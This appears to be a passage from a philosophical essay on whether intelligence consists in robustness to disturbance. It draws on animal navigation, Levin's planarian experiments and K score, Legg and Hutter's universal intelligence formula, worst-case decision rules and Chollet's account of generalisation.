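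In another test, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) trained rats to cross a round table and follow an alley with several turns to reach food. They then blocked the alley and added 18 straight paths that fanned out from the table. The rats tried the old alley, returned, looked into several of the new paths and chose one. About 36% took the path that led almost to where the food had been, compared with the 5 or 6% expected if the rats had spread evenly across the paths. Tolman concluded that rats form something like a map of their surroundings. However, a lamp stood near the food, and critics have pointed out that the rats could have headed for it without any map.

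The lamp matters because what success by a new route shows depends on which other explanations the experiment rules out. Macfarlane's result rules out a fixed chain of movements, and Tolman and Honzik's is hard to explain by a fixed order of preference among paths. Neither rules out every simpler explanation, and each covers a narrow class of perturbations.

### The wasp that starts again

The usual example of failure is a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. The wasp paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. In the nineteenth century the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a short distance during the inspection. The wasp dragged it back to the entrance and inspected the burrow again. Fabre repeated this some forty times with one wasp, and she did the same every time. Daniel Dennett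 and Douglas Hofstadter, among others, made the wasp a standard illustration of behaviour that looks thoughtful until somebody interferes with it.

In *The Sphex Story* (2013), the philosopher Fred Keijzer compared the retellings with the observations. Fabre had reported that wasps from another colony stopped inspecting after two or three displacements and pulled the cricket straight in. Later observers also found that wasps varied. Keijzer argues that cognitive scientists kept repeating the neat version because it contrasted conveniently with flexible human thought.

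Even in the simplified version of the story, the wasp is a poor example of brittleness. She undoes the disturbance every time, and a single displacement delays her by only a minute or so. A second inspection is not obviously foolish either, since something may have entered the burrow while she was away. In Fabre's forty trials, the wasp was robust to having her prey moved but always restored the situation by the same means. By James's criterion, the wasps that changed their routine did better, although both kinds could provision their nests.

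### Problem spaces beyond movement

The developmental biologist Michael Levin applies James's criterion to systems that do not move about at all. Fields and Levin define a space as a collection of states with some notion of distance between them, and intelligence as competence in navigating such a space. They discuss these four:

| Space | What a state consists of | An example of navigation |
|---|---|---|
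| Movement | the position of a body | a rat takes another path to food |
| Physiology | chemical and electrical conditions | an insulin pump keeps blood sugar within limits |
| Body form | the arrangement of cells and organs | a tadpole's displaced eyes and jaws find their places |
| Gene expression | how active each gene is | a flatworm adapts to a poison |

The tadpole is one of several cases in Levin (2019), *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"*. When experimenters rearrange the organs of a tadpole's face, the organs move along abnormal paths and stop once they have formed a largely normal frog's face. Developing kidneys are a closer match to Romeo, because the mechanism changes while the end stays the same. In cross-section, a kidney tubule is normally a ring of about ten cells, which build it by signalling to one another. If experimenters make the cells very large, a single cell bends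 round on itself and forms a tubule of the same diameter. Levin (2023), *Bioelectric networks*, adds tadpoles whose only eye was on the tail. They could still learn a task that required colour vision, although none of their ancestors had been wired this way.

The definition in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (Levin, 2022) also requires a system to avoid getting trapped in local minima, states from which every small step leads away from the goal, though a better state exists further off. The filings at the card and the bubbles under the jar are stuck in such states. *Collective intelligence* (McMillen and Levin, 2024) makes the same contrast with a bar magnet behind an obstacle, and suggests that an intelligent system differs by continually surveying its surroundings for other paths. It argues that a group of cells can survey a larger area than one cell, and so has more routes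 to choose from.

Levin also compares agents by the size of their goals. An agent's *cognitive light cone* is the region of space and time containing the events it can measure, model and try to affect. The name comes from physics, where an event's light cone contains everything that it could influence or that could have influenced it. A single cell regulates its own acidity from moment to moment. The cells of a salamander's stump together rebuild a whole limb and then stop. A person may work for something that will happen on the other side of the world after her death. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* distinguishes this cone from the set of states that an agent can physically occupy. For example, a boulder in a landslide may travel a long way without having any distant goals.

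The light cone measures robustness under some definitions but not others. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, define the light cone by the goals that a system can reliably achieve despite external obstacles and disturbance of its own parts, which makes robustness part of the measure. Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, define it by the goals that a system can pursue, and they hold that an agent can pursue a goal it has no chance of reaching. A person who campaigns without success for world peace has an enormous light cone under the second definition, but may have a modest one under the first.

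### A list of marks

Levin and Resnik adopt James's criterion as their definition of intelligence. They treat goal-directedness as a family-resemblance concept, whose instances have overlapping features but no single feature common to all, and do not look for necessary and sufficient conditions. They list 26 marks, from persistence to morality, and hold that a system's degree of intelligence roughly corresponds to how many it has.

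Six of the marks bear directly on disturbance:

- Persistence is continuing to work towards a goal despite difficulties.
- Plasticity covers different starting points, as it did for Nagel, and also being open to having the goal changed.
- Diversity is having several ways to reach it, as a body can cool itself by sweating, panting or moving into the shade.
- Ingenuity is choosing a method to suit the circumstances, like a bird that builds with grass where there are no pine needles.
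- Novelty is using a method that the agent has no experience of, like a bird trapped in an airport that nests on a steel beam.
- Delayed gratification includes moving away from a goal for a time in order to reach it later, as James's frog does.

The other marks include learning, planning, language, consciousness and metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking). Levin and Resnik set persistence and plasticity as the minimum for any degree of intelligence. They say a thermostat has both and granite has neither, so their view does not imply that all matter is intelligent.

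This minimum is lower than their definition requires. A simple thermostat can start from 12 °C or 17 °C, and its owner can change the setting, but it has only one means of warming the room. If intelligence is the capacity to achieve a goal by different means, diversity is the most important mark, and the thermostat lacks it. Levin and Resnik can reply that intelligence comes in degrees and has to begin somewhere. But James drew the line between systems that only press towards a goal and intelligent ones that go round an obstacle, and Levin and Resnik's minimum counts some of the first kind as intelligent.

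Like Shah's proposal, the list has no weights, so it gives no way to rank a persistent agent without language against one that reasons well but gives up at the first obstacle. Levin and Resnik accept a good deal of imprecision because they judge a description by how useful it is. When they call a tissue goal-directed, they are predicting that an experimenter will control it more effectively by changing its goal than by directing each of its parts. They also insist that complicated or unpredictable behaviour is not evidence of intelligence, and that an experimenter has to disturb the system to see what it can do. On this point they are closer to Tolman than to the retellers of the wasp story.

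### The dispute over borrowed words

Several philosophers and psychologists object to describing cells and tissues in this vocabulary. Chis-Ciure and Levin answer three of these objections.

Frederick Adams (2018) holds that biologists who write about the "memory" or "decisions" of cells and plants are stretching these terms into metaphors. For Adams, cognition proper needs internal states that are about something, can represent it under one aspect rather than another, and can get it wrong. As an example of the second condition, someone may hope to meet the mayor without hoping to meet the man next door, even if the mayor is the man next door.

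Chis-Ciure and Levin cite planarians in reply. These flatworms can regrow a whole body from a fragment. After experimenters alter the pattern of voltages across its tissues, a worm still looks normal and has one head, but if someone then cuts it, the middle piece grows two. Worms regrown from that piece also grow two heads when they are cut again, in plain water and with unaltered genes. *Physiological controls of large-scale patterning in planarian regeneration* reports that briefly blocking the channels between cells has the same lasting effect. Chis-Ciure and Levin conclude that the voltage pattern represents the body to be built after an injury, not the worm's current body. As an example of error, they cite development that goes wrong. In *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies*, the same sort of blockade made worms of one species regrow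 heads shaped like those of other species.

The two-headed worms are good evidence that the tissue stores a target separately from its present state, which a marble in a bowl does not do. They are weaker evidence for Adams's second condition, because the worm's two patterns lead to different outcomes, one head or two, rather than representing the same outcome in two ways. Intelligence may not require that condition, since James's criterion doesn't mention it and a system could find its way around obstacles without meeting it.

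Loy and co-authors (2021) raise an empirical objection. They reviewed a century of experiments on learning by association in single-celled organisms, including the bacterium *E. coli*, *Paramecium* and the slime mould *Physarum*, and found clear limitations and results that other laboratories could not fully replicate. Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that such experiments are difficult and welcome the correction. They add, following the zoologist Lars Chittka, that no sharp line separates simple learning from cognition, since the same nerve circuits can support both. This point concerns how to classify learning that has been demonstrated, so it does not resolve the replication problem. The objection weakens claims such as Levin's that *Physarum* learns to cross noxious chemicals for a reward. It does not affect the kidney tubule and flatworm cases, because neither depends on learning by association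 in a single cell.

### Flatworms in barium

The case that Levin and his colleagues cite most often for problem solving without a brain's guidance is an experiment by Emmons-Bell and colleagues (2019). They kept planarians of the species *Dugesia japonica* in a weak solution of barium chloride. Barium blocks the channels through which potassium passes in and out of cells, and nerve tissue depends heavily on those channels. Chis-Ciure and Levin summarise the course of events:

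1. Within 72 hours, about 83% of the worms lost the front of the body.
2. After about 15 days, still in barium, the stumps produced a bud of new tissue.
3. By day 37 the worms had heads of normal shape that tolerated barium.
4. If adapted worms then spent 30 days in fresh water, they lost their tolerance, and a second exposure destroyed the head within 24 hours.

The last step suggests that the worms had adjusted the activity of their genes without any lasting genetic change. When Emmons-Bell and colleagues compared gene activity in adapted and ordinary heads, they found differences in 1.98% of 138,026 known coding sequences, or about 2,700. One that became active encodes an ion channel called TRPM. A drug that inhibits TRPM channels removed the tolerance, which is evidence that this change helps cause it.

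The planarian is resilient, and its new head is robust to barium at that concentration. Fields and Levin argue that the worm also faces a hard search problem. Planarians do not meet barium in the wild, so they have not evolved a specific response to it. Bacteria can survive a new poison because a few mutants among billions happen to resist it and multiply, but a planarian's cells do not turn over fast enough for that. Trying every pattern of gene activity would take far too long, and many patterns would kill the cells. This leaves the question of how the cells find the few changes that help.

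Fields and Levin suggest, without claiming to know, that the cells may respond to a general condition, such as an abnormal voltage across their membranes, rather than to barium itself. Many things could cause this condition, including some that flatworms have met throughout their history, and one stored response could deal with all of them. This would be a sensible way to survive a new poison, and Fields and Levin regard it as a simple form of generalisation. But it would also mean that the worm hardly searches, because evolution had already supplied a route to the right region of gene expression.

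The 2019 experiment pooled tissue from many worms, so it could not show whether different worms had found different solutions. Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin (2026), in *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor*, individually analysed 12 worms that had each lived alone in barium and regrown a head. Ten had similar patterns of gene activity and two had a somewhat different one. The division is tentative because the smaller group had only two worms, but the results don't fit the idea that each worm finds its own solution among many. Only two gene transcripts differed consistently between worms that regrew their heads alone and worms kept in groups of 30.

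We would expect this agreement if the worms share a ready-made response, but it could also come from a search with only one or two good solutions. Measuring gene activity destroys the worm, so nobody has yet tracked these changes in a single animal. Kapsetaki and colleagues also correct the picture from the 2019 experiment, which did not separate the effects of barium from those of regrowing a head. Of the 132 genes whose activity distinguished the barium worms from intact worms in plain water, 42 also changed in worms that had regrown from tail pieces without barium.

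### Scoring a search

Chis-Ciure and Levin turn the idea of an efficient search into a number. They describe a problem space by five things: the possible states, the moves between them, the moves that are impossible, a standard that ranks states as better or worse, and a horizon, which is how many steps ahead the system can take into account. Each move has a cost. They then compare the average cost for the organism to reach its goal, τ(agent), with the average cost for a searcher that chooses among the same moves at random, τ(blind):

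K = log₁₀ [τ(blind) / τ(agent)].

A K score of 0 means the organism does no better than chance. Each additional point means it is ten times as efficient, so an organism with a K of 3 is a thousand times as efficient as chance. If a search consists of independent stages whose efficiency ratios multiply, their K values add.

Chis-Ciure and Levin's first example is the amoeba *Dictyostelium*, which crawls up a gradient of a chemical signal to a patch of food 100 micrometres away, about ten times its own length. They base the blind searcher on the random movement of real amoebas, which has a measured diffusion coefficient D of 30 to 40 square micrometres per minute. A random walker needs a time of roughly L²/D to cover a distance L, so the blind search takes 250 to 333 minutes, or 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. They put the time for an amoeba that follows the gradient at 100 seconds. The ratio is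 between 150 and 200, which gives a K between 2.18 and 2.30. They note that another common formula, L²/2D, would halve the blind time and lower K by 0.3.

The 100 seconds looks too short, judging by another figure they give. The amoeba moves by pushing out projections of about 3 micrometres, roughly one every 15 seconds. Even if each projection carried the whole cell forward by its full length, travelling 100 micrometres would take about 500 seconds. Using 500 seconds reduces the ratio to between 30 and 40 and K to about 1.5. The amoeba still does much better than chance, but by less than the published range suggests.

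For the flatworms they assume that tolerance to barium requires a particular change in ten of the 2,700 genes at once. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten genes out of 2,700.
2. The worm has about 100,000 stem cells, and each tries one new combination every time it divides, which is every 30 hours.
3. Trying every combination once takes 5.6 × 10²² rounds of division, or about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds.
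4. The real worm needs 37 days, or 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds.
5. The ratio is about 2 × 10²¹, so K is about 21.

Chis-Ciure and Levin call this a conservative estimate, because the adaptation probably involves more than ten genes, and more genes would mean more combinations.

### How much depends on the blind searcher

No experiment supplied the number ten. Keeping every other assumption and changing only this one gives very different scores:

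| Genes that must change together | K |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 21.3 |
| 20 | 43.7 |

If two genes are enough, the worm does barely better than chance, and if it needs twenty, its score doubles. The worm's behaviour is the same in every row. K also depends on the pool of candidate genes, and falls from 21 to about 8 if the 2,700 are replaced with the 132 of Kapsetaki and colleagues. They examined whole worms, not just heads, and used different criteria for what counted as a change, so the lower figure doesn't correct the original. But it shows that measuring in another way can lower the score by thirteen orders of magnitude.

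The calculation also assumes that only one combination works and that a cell gains nothing until all ten changes are in place. If one in a million combinations worked, K would drop by 6. If each change helped a little on its own, and the worm could keep and spread the changes that helped, 100,000 cells could test all 2,700 genes in a single round of division, and ten rounds would take 300 hours (12.5 days). Trial and error with a way of keeping improvements would then beat the real worm without any insight. Nobody knows whether single changes do help in this way, so for now a K of 21 mostly measures the difficulty of the imagined problem.

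In the amoeba's case the blind searcher is more realistic, but it is itself an amoeba that already crawls, holds itself together and pushes out projections, so K measures only the advantage of following the gradient. K also depends on the size of the arena. L²/D estimates the time a walker needs to wander a certain distance, not the time it needs to hit a patch in a certain direction. On an unlimited plane, a random walker's average time to find a patch is infinite, so K is finite only if the arena has walls or the calculation uses an approximation in their place.

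Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that K is only as good as its baseline. They ask whether a random walk for a small circuit of brain cells should move through the strengths of the connections, the firing rates or the exact sequences of impulses, since the choice would change the score. They see K's merit as forcing researchers to state such choices openly, so that others can dispute them. The table above is possible only because they stated their own choices.

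Chis-Ciure and Levin also offer K as part of an answer to the philosopher Carrie Figdor (2022), who argues that researchers cannot assign the same cognitive function to a cell, a worm and a human just because all three do something similar. Biologists identify a trait partly by its evolutionary history, so they do not treat a bird's wing and a beetle's wing as the same trait, because the two evolved separately even though both serve for flight. Figdor argues that cognitive functions likewise evolve together with the structures that carry them out. Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that observers can only infer another system's mind from its behaviour, and should judge that inference by the discoveries it leads to. They add that their method ties each score to measurable details of a particular organism and expresses the resources used in physical units such as energy.

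Both of their worked examples, however, measure the search in seconds. The amoeba spends that time crawling, while the flatworm spends it dividing cells and building a head, and the two blind searchers used as baselines have nothing in common. The scores of 2 and 21 therefore do not show that a flatworm, or its tissues, are more intelligent than an amoeba. Figdor's objection still allows comparisons within one species and one task, where K is most informative because researchers could hold the baseline fixed.

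### Search efficiency and robustness

Even with a perfect baseline, K would not measure robustness, because a system can have a positive K without meeting any obstacle. Iron filings with no card in their way do, since they reach a magnet much sooner than filings shaken at random. Chis-Ciure and Levin define intelligence as effective search "despite unforeseen obstacles", and their formalism can represent an obstacle as a move that turns out to be impossible. But the amoeba in the calculation climbs a gradient with nothing in its path, which is the one condition in which James saw no difference between Romeo and the filings. The flatworm's score includes only one obstacle, barium at a single concentration.

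A measure of robustness also has to count failures, and there is no settled way to include them in K. If an organism never reaches its goal, the time it takes is infinite, and a single failure makes the average infinite too. If researchers leave failures out, an amoeba that finds the food in 100 seconds on one attempt in ten, and otherwise starves, gets the same score as one that finds it in 100 seconds every time. The flatworm's 37 days is the time for a worm that completes a new head. Some of the worms that Kapsetaki and colleagues put in barium died, and the researchers analysed only those that had fully regenerated. This was reasonable for comparing successful solutions, but a claim of robustness would need the proportion of worms that succeeded.

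A system can also be robust without searching efficiently. Ashby's homeostat searched at random and would have a K of about 0, yet it recovered even from a complication that nobody had planned for. A researcher could make K a better indicator of robustness by calculating it before and after blocking a route, with the same baseline and a time limit for failures, and repeating this across a stated class of obstacles. The drop in K would show how much efficiency the organism loses when it has to take another route, and the proportion of runs completed within the limit would show how often it still reaches the goal.

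## Whether Legg and Hutter's definition already contains robustness

Shah's proposal needs weights for tasks and disturbances but does not include them. An earlier paper, Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), defines intelligence with a formula that fixes every weight. In words, intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". If a disturbed environment counts as one of these environments, the definition already measures robustness, and the constitutive thesis needs no separate argument.

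### The formula and its symbols

In each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible, and the environment determines what earns it. In the Two Coins Game, for example, the player guesses in each round whether two coin tosses will produce 0, 1 or 2 heads, and a correct guess earns a reward.

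The *universal intelligence* of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- π is the agent's policy.
- μ is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ, averaged over chance events.
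- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ on a chosen general-purpose computer, the *reference machine*. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a short loop prints it. A random string of that length almost certainly has a high one.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each additional bit of program halves it.

Some environments must count for more than others, because infinitely many equal weights cannot add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a polynomial also fits these four numbers and gives 58 next. An agent that expects simple patterns does well on average under these weights.

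A theoretical agent called AIXI achieves the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience, weights each one by simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly or calculate K exactly, so Υ defines intelligence but is not a practical test of it.

### A disturbed environment is another environment

The formula has no term for robustness, but it may not need one. A programmer can turn a simulation of the cup robot's kitchen into one in which somebody moves the cup by adding an instruction. If the instruction takes 4 bits, the disturbed kitchen has 1/16 of the weight of the ordinary one, however long the original program is. Environments can also involve chance, so one short addition can cover a kitchen in which somebody moves the cup on one day in ten.

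The Two Coins Game shows how Legg and Hutter's definition rewards robustness. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right in half of the rounds. If the coins are replaced with ones that land heads nine times in ten, two heads come up in 81% of rounds and one head in only 18%. A player that always guesses one head drops from 50% to 18%, while a player that counts the results and adjusts its guess soon approaches 81%. The two players do almost equally well with fair coins, but the biased versions add more to the Υ of the player that adjusts.

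Legg and Hutter want their definition to capture flexibility. They argue that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

How much robustness raises an agent's score depends on how many disturbances there are and how many bits it takes to describe each one. Suppose an ordinary environment has weight 1 and each disturbed variant takes 4 more bits to describe, so its weight is 1/16. (The true weights are far smaller, but only their ratios affect the comparison.) A brittle agent scores 1 in the ordinary environment and 0 in every variant. A steady agent scores 0.8 everywhere, so with 2 variants its total is 0.8 × (1 + 2/16) = 0.9, which is less than the brittle agent's total of 1.

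| Number of variants | Brittle agent's total | Steady agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The steady agent gives up a fifth of the baseline performance, so it scores higher overall only if there are more than four variants. If each disturbance took 20 bits to describe, the two agents would tie at 262,144 variants.

There is also a limit to how much robustness can add to an agent's score. Four bits can distinguish only 16 additions to a program, so the variants together weigh at most as much as the ordinary environment. Longer additions do not raise this limit, because each extra bit doubles their possible number and halves their weight. Mixing lengths does not raise it either, because the machine has to be able to tell where each program ends, which restricts how many short ones there can be. A steady agent that scores less than 0.5 can therefore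 never overtake the brittle one, unless some variants have shorter descriptions of their own.

### What an average allows

With 2 variants, the brittle agent scores higher because its extra 0.2 in the ordinary environment outweighs its complete failure in every disturbed environment, a trade-off that an airline would not accept in an autopilot.

Success at a different task can also make up for failures. A perturbation leaves the goal unchanged, but Legg and Hutter make the goal part of the environment, as the rule that determines the reward. A kitchen where the cup has been moved and a kitchen whose owner wants a plate instead are therefore two separate environments, and a robot can make up for failing in the first by succeeding in the second.

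Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions earned rewards after which observations, and takes the action with the best record nine times out of ten. The program has a higher Υ than Deep Blue because it can exploit regularities in a vast number of simple environments, but it would lose any serious game of chess, whether or not the rules had been changed. Its score reflects how many different goals it can achieve to some extent, and gives little indication of how well it achieves any one of them when disturbed. Legg and Hutter grant that a more accurate framework would have a goal system separate from both agent and environment. A researcher could then hold the goal fixed and vary only the disturbances.

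Averaging over time also gives late failures little weight. Because the total reward in an environment cannot exceed 1, the reward still to come must eventually dwindle. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent earns 2^(−k) in round k if its action differs from its previous action. The rewards from round 11 onwards total less than 0.001, so an agent that breaks down completely in round 11 loses almost no reward.

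Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove a more general result for a version of Υ that discounts later rewards. An agent that follows a table of AIXI's choices for the first k rounds and then repeats a single action forever can score arbitrarily close to AIXI if k is large enough. During those k rounds it handles disturbances as well as AIXI does, because the table has an entry for every possible history, but afterwards it cannot respond to anything.

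### Damage that no environment can cause

An environment in E can change anything except the agent. The policy takes the complete history as its input, and no environment can erase part of that history or alter the policy. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object to this sharp boundary between agent and environment. They argue that real agents form their boundaries and capacities gradually, a process the definition leaves out.

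A defender of the definition can make it cover more perturbations by moving the boundary between agent and environment. If the agent is only the cup robot's control program, the weak motor is part of the environment, where the same command now produces a smaller movement. Similarly, a reversed connection in Ashby's homeostat is an environmental disturbance if the agent is only the stepping switches. An environment can even stop sending observations, which Leike and Hutter say one may interpret as the agent's death.

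However far inward we move the boundary between agent and environment, some part of the machine remains inside the agent. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, Υ, does not capture how well that part withstands damage. Suppose two machines follow the same policy, but one has a backup for every component and the other stops when a single component fails. They have the same Υ, because Υ depends only on the policy. Legg and Hutter deliberately exclude internal structure from their definition, and would call even a gigantic table of precomputed answers intelligent if it did well enough. A researcher could calculate Υ for many damaged versions of each machine and compare the results, but this would require the facts about internal structure that the definition excludes.

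### Dependence on the reference machine

A program's length depends on the machine that runs it, because an operation built into one machine may take many instructions on another. Legg and Hutter point out that any general-purpose machine can imitate any other using a fixed extra program, so switching machines changes K by at most the length of that program. They acknowledge that the switch can still change which of two agents scores higher.

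A difference of even a few bits can change which agent wins. If each disturbance in the worked example takes 2 bits to describe on the chosen machine instead of 4, each variant weighs 1/4, and the steady agent wins with only 2 variants, by 1.2 to 1.0.

Leike and Hutter show how far the choice of weights can distort the scores. They imagine an environment in which one first action brings full reward forever and the other brings none. They then give this environment 99.9% of the total weight, which the rules for choosing weights allow. Every agent scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on its first action. If the rewarded action is to do nothing, an agent that never does anything scores close to the maximum. The change needed is small, because cutting the weight of every other environment to a thousandth has the same effect as making each of their programs about 10 bits longer.

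Another of their constructions, the *dogmatic prior*, affects how an agent learns. It gives heavy weight to a world that looks ordinary as long as the agent follows some fixed policy, but that gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. AIXI with this prior keeps to the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. It never learns that departing would not end its rewards, because that world and the ordinary one produce the same observations until it departs. A system that only predicts does not get stuck like this, since it receives the data that correct its errors whatever it expected, while an agent has to try an action to learn about it.

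The obvious response is to allow only reasonable reference machines. Legg and Hutter suggest limiting the machine's complexity, and expect the choice among simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their constructions are unnatural, but know of no satisfactory test for whether a machine is natural. Markus Müller tried to weight machines by how easily they imitate one another, and found that no stable set of weights exists.

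If Legg and Hutter's definition is read as a claim about robustness, the reference machine serves as a class of perturbations with probabilities, because it fixes how much each disturbance counts. But the weights depend on program length, which has no particular connection with how often disturbances happen in kitchens or on roads. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which starts without any knowledge of the Earth. Google's driving system starts with a good deal of such knowledge, though it would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

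### Judging by the worst case

Someone who dislikes the average can use a minimum instead. In a robust decision problem, a designer specifies a set M of possible environments and looks for the policy that does best in the environment least favourable to it:

choose π to maximise the smallest V(π, μ) for μ in M.

Ranking agents by their worst score is the *maximin* rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied in 1950. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, contrast it with Legg and Hutter's measure, which is an average of the kind used in Bayesian decision theory. In the worked example, the steady agent's worst score is 0.8 and the brittle agent's is 0, so the steady agent wins whenever there is at least one variant. Maximin doesn't use the weights, so the choice of reference machine doesn't affect the result.

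This rule favors overly cautious agents. The steady agent would still win if it scored only 0.01 everywhere and the disturbance happened once in a million years. A robot following this rule might move slowly across a dry floor all year because the floor could be wet. The bird in Gluck and colleagues' example would lay one egg instead of two and raise fewer young on average.

Leonard Savage criticised this pessimism in 1951 and suggested an alternative based on regret. An agent's regret in an environment is the difference between its score and the best score that any available agent gets there. The *minimax-regret* rule selects the agent whose largest regret is smallest. In the worked example, the steady agent's largest regret is 0.2, in the ordinary environment, and the brittle agent's is 0.8, in the variants. The following table shows which agent wins under each rule as the steady agent's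 score changes:

| Steady agent's score | Average, 2 variants | Average, 8 variants | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | steady | steady | steady | steady |
| 0.8 | brittle | steady | steady | steady |
| 0.6 | brittle | brittle | steady | steady |
| 0.3 | brittle | brittle | steady | brittle |

The regret rule still protects against collapse, but it doesn't prefer an agent that is almost useless everywhere.

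Neither rule can replace the average in Legg and Hutter's definition as it stands, because the set E is too large. E contains an environment that gives no reward whatever the agent does, so every agent's worst score is 0. For any agent with a fixed first action, E also contains an environment that gives no reward after that action and full reward after any other, so the agent's largest regret is 1. The least controversial rule in decision theory is to discard an option if another is never worse and sometimes better. Leike and Hutter use similar tailor-made environments to prove that even this rule eliminates no policies over such a set of environments.

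An example from Legg and Hutter shows both the appeal of caution and its limits. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each. You get the note if you say yes, and he keeps it if you say no. After a few rounds you have learned to say yes, but he shoots you if you say yes to the thirteenth note. Legg and Hutter hold that yes was still the intelligent answer given what you knew, and that someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might have said no and survived by luck.

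If M contains the game with the gun and the same game without it, the maximin choice is to say no to the thirteenth note, at a cost of $10. But in an equally simple version of the game, anyone who says no is shot. If M also contains that version, the worst outcome is death whether the player says yes or no, so the maximin rule can't decide between them. A worst-case rule is therefore useful only if its user has reasons to include some dangers and leave out others.

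### Robustness as the lowest grade of generalisation

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, gives robustness a modest place. He ranks systems by how well they generalise, by which he means how well they handle situations that differ from those they met before:

| Grade | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | nothing new, since nothing is uncertain | a program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possibility |
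| Local, or "robustness" | new cases from a known distribution, including disturbances that somebody anticipated | a classifier that tells new pictures of cats from pictures of dogs |
| Broad, or "flexibility" | a wide category of related tasks, including situations that its makers could not foresee | a robot that can enter a random kitchen and make coffee |
| Extreme | entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones | a human |

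Sussman uses "robustness" to mean acceptable behaviour in unanticipated situations, which Chollet would count as flexibility. Chollet uses the word for almost the opposite, his lowest grade of generalisation, which covers a narrow class of perturbations known in advance. His higher grades cover wider classes as well as new goals. Sussman and Chollet can therefore disagree about the importance of "robustness" while agreeing about every system.

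His objection to measures of performance is more substantial. He argues that skill at a task does not prove intelligence, because developers can produce skill by building in knowledge or supplying training data. For example, a program could store a good action for each of many situations and, in a new situation, use the action stored for the most similar one. With unlimited data, it could master any video game. But more data would not improve its ability to deal with novelty, which depends entirely on its fixed way of judging similarity.

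Chollet gives the real example of OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. After training on 45,000 years of play, it beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, it took only days for people who were not champions to find ways to beat it reliably. In effect, they searched for perturbations and found some that the training had not covered.

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, taking into account a system's prior knowledge and experience and the difficulty of the generalisation. If two robots can both fetch a cup from anywhere on a table and now behave in the same way, they get the same score on Legg and Hutter's measure, Υ. But if one practised with 10,000 cup positions and the other with five, the second is more intelligent on Chollet's account. Legg and Hutter's measure does favour fast learning during the test, because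 a slow learner collects less reward. But their definition leaves out limits on computing resources, unlike that of Pei Wang, who defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources.

One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, questions his definition. The speaker accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive notion reduces to it. A defender of the evidential thesis could take the same position on robustness.

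### The dispute over simplicity

Because so much depends on the weights, a critic can accept the rest of Legg and Hutter's definition and still reject its results. The economists Dominitz and Manski do roughly this. They welcome relating intelligence to performance in many environments, but know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely. They argue that people differ greatly over what counts as simple, and that nature contains simple and complex things side by side. They also cite Tom Sterkenburg's recent defence of Occam's razor in machine learning, which justifies simplicity as a means to successful learning without assuming that the truth is simple.

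Their main concern is decisions based on incomplete data, where a simple assumption can be misleading. In July 2025, 67.1% of households responded to the Current Population Survey in the United States. Suppose that 60% of the responding households in a survey with that response rate owned a car. The simplest assumption is that the other households are no different, so 60% of all households own one. Without this assumption, the true figure could be anything from about 40%, if none of the others owns a car, to about 73%, if all of them do. A larger survey with the same response rate would not narrow this range. A transport plan that works only if the figure is 60% is therefore brittle, even though the assumption behind it is simple.

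Legg and Hutter's partial answer is that weights over infinitely many environments have to shrink towards zero, so any scheme must give very little weight to all but a finite number of them. This shows that some environments must get more weight than others, but not that the ones with the shortest programs should.

Dominitz and Manski also question whether choosing between the average and the worst case has anything to do with intelligence. Decision theory, as they present it, does not treat any of the average, the maximin rule or the minimax-regret rule as more intelligent than the others. On that view, someone who prefers the steady agent may care more about avoiding disaster, which fits the thesis that robustness is a virtue separate from intelligence.

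Dominitz and Manski locate intelligence in an earlier step, choosing which possibilities to take seriously. A decision maker who considers too few treats guesses as knowledge, while one who considers too many wastes good information. An intelligent designer of the cup robot would prepare it for wet floors and moved cups, but not for a reversal of gravity. Choosing a class of perturbations is therefore itself a test of intelligence. They admit, however, that calling for a "realistic" set of possibilities only replaces one vague word with another.

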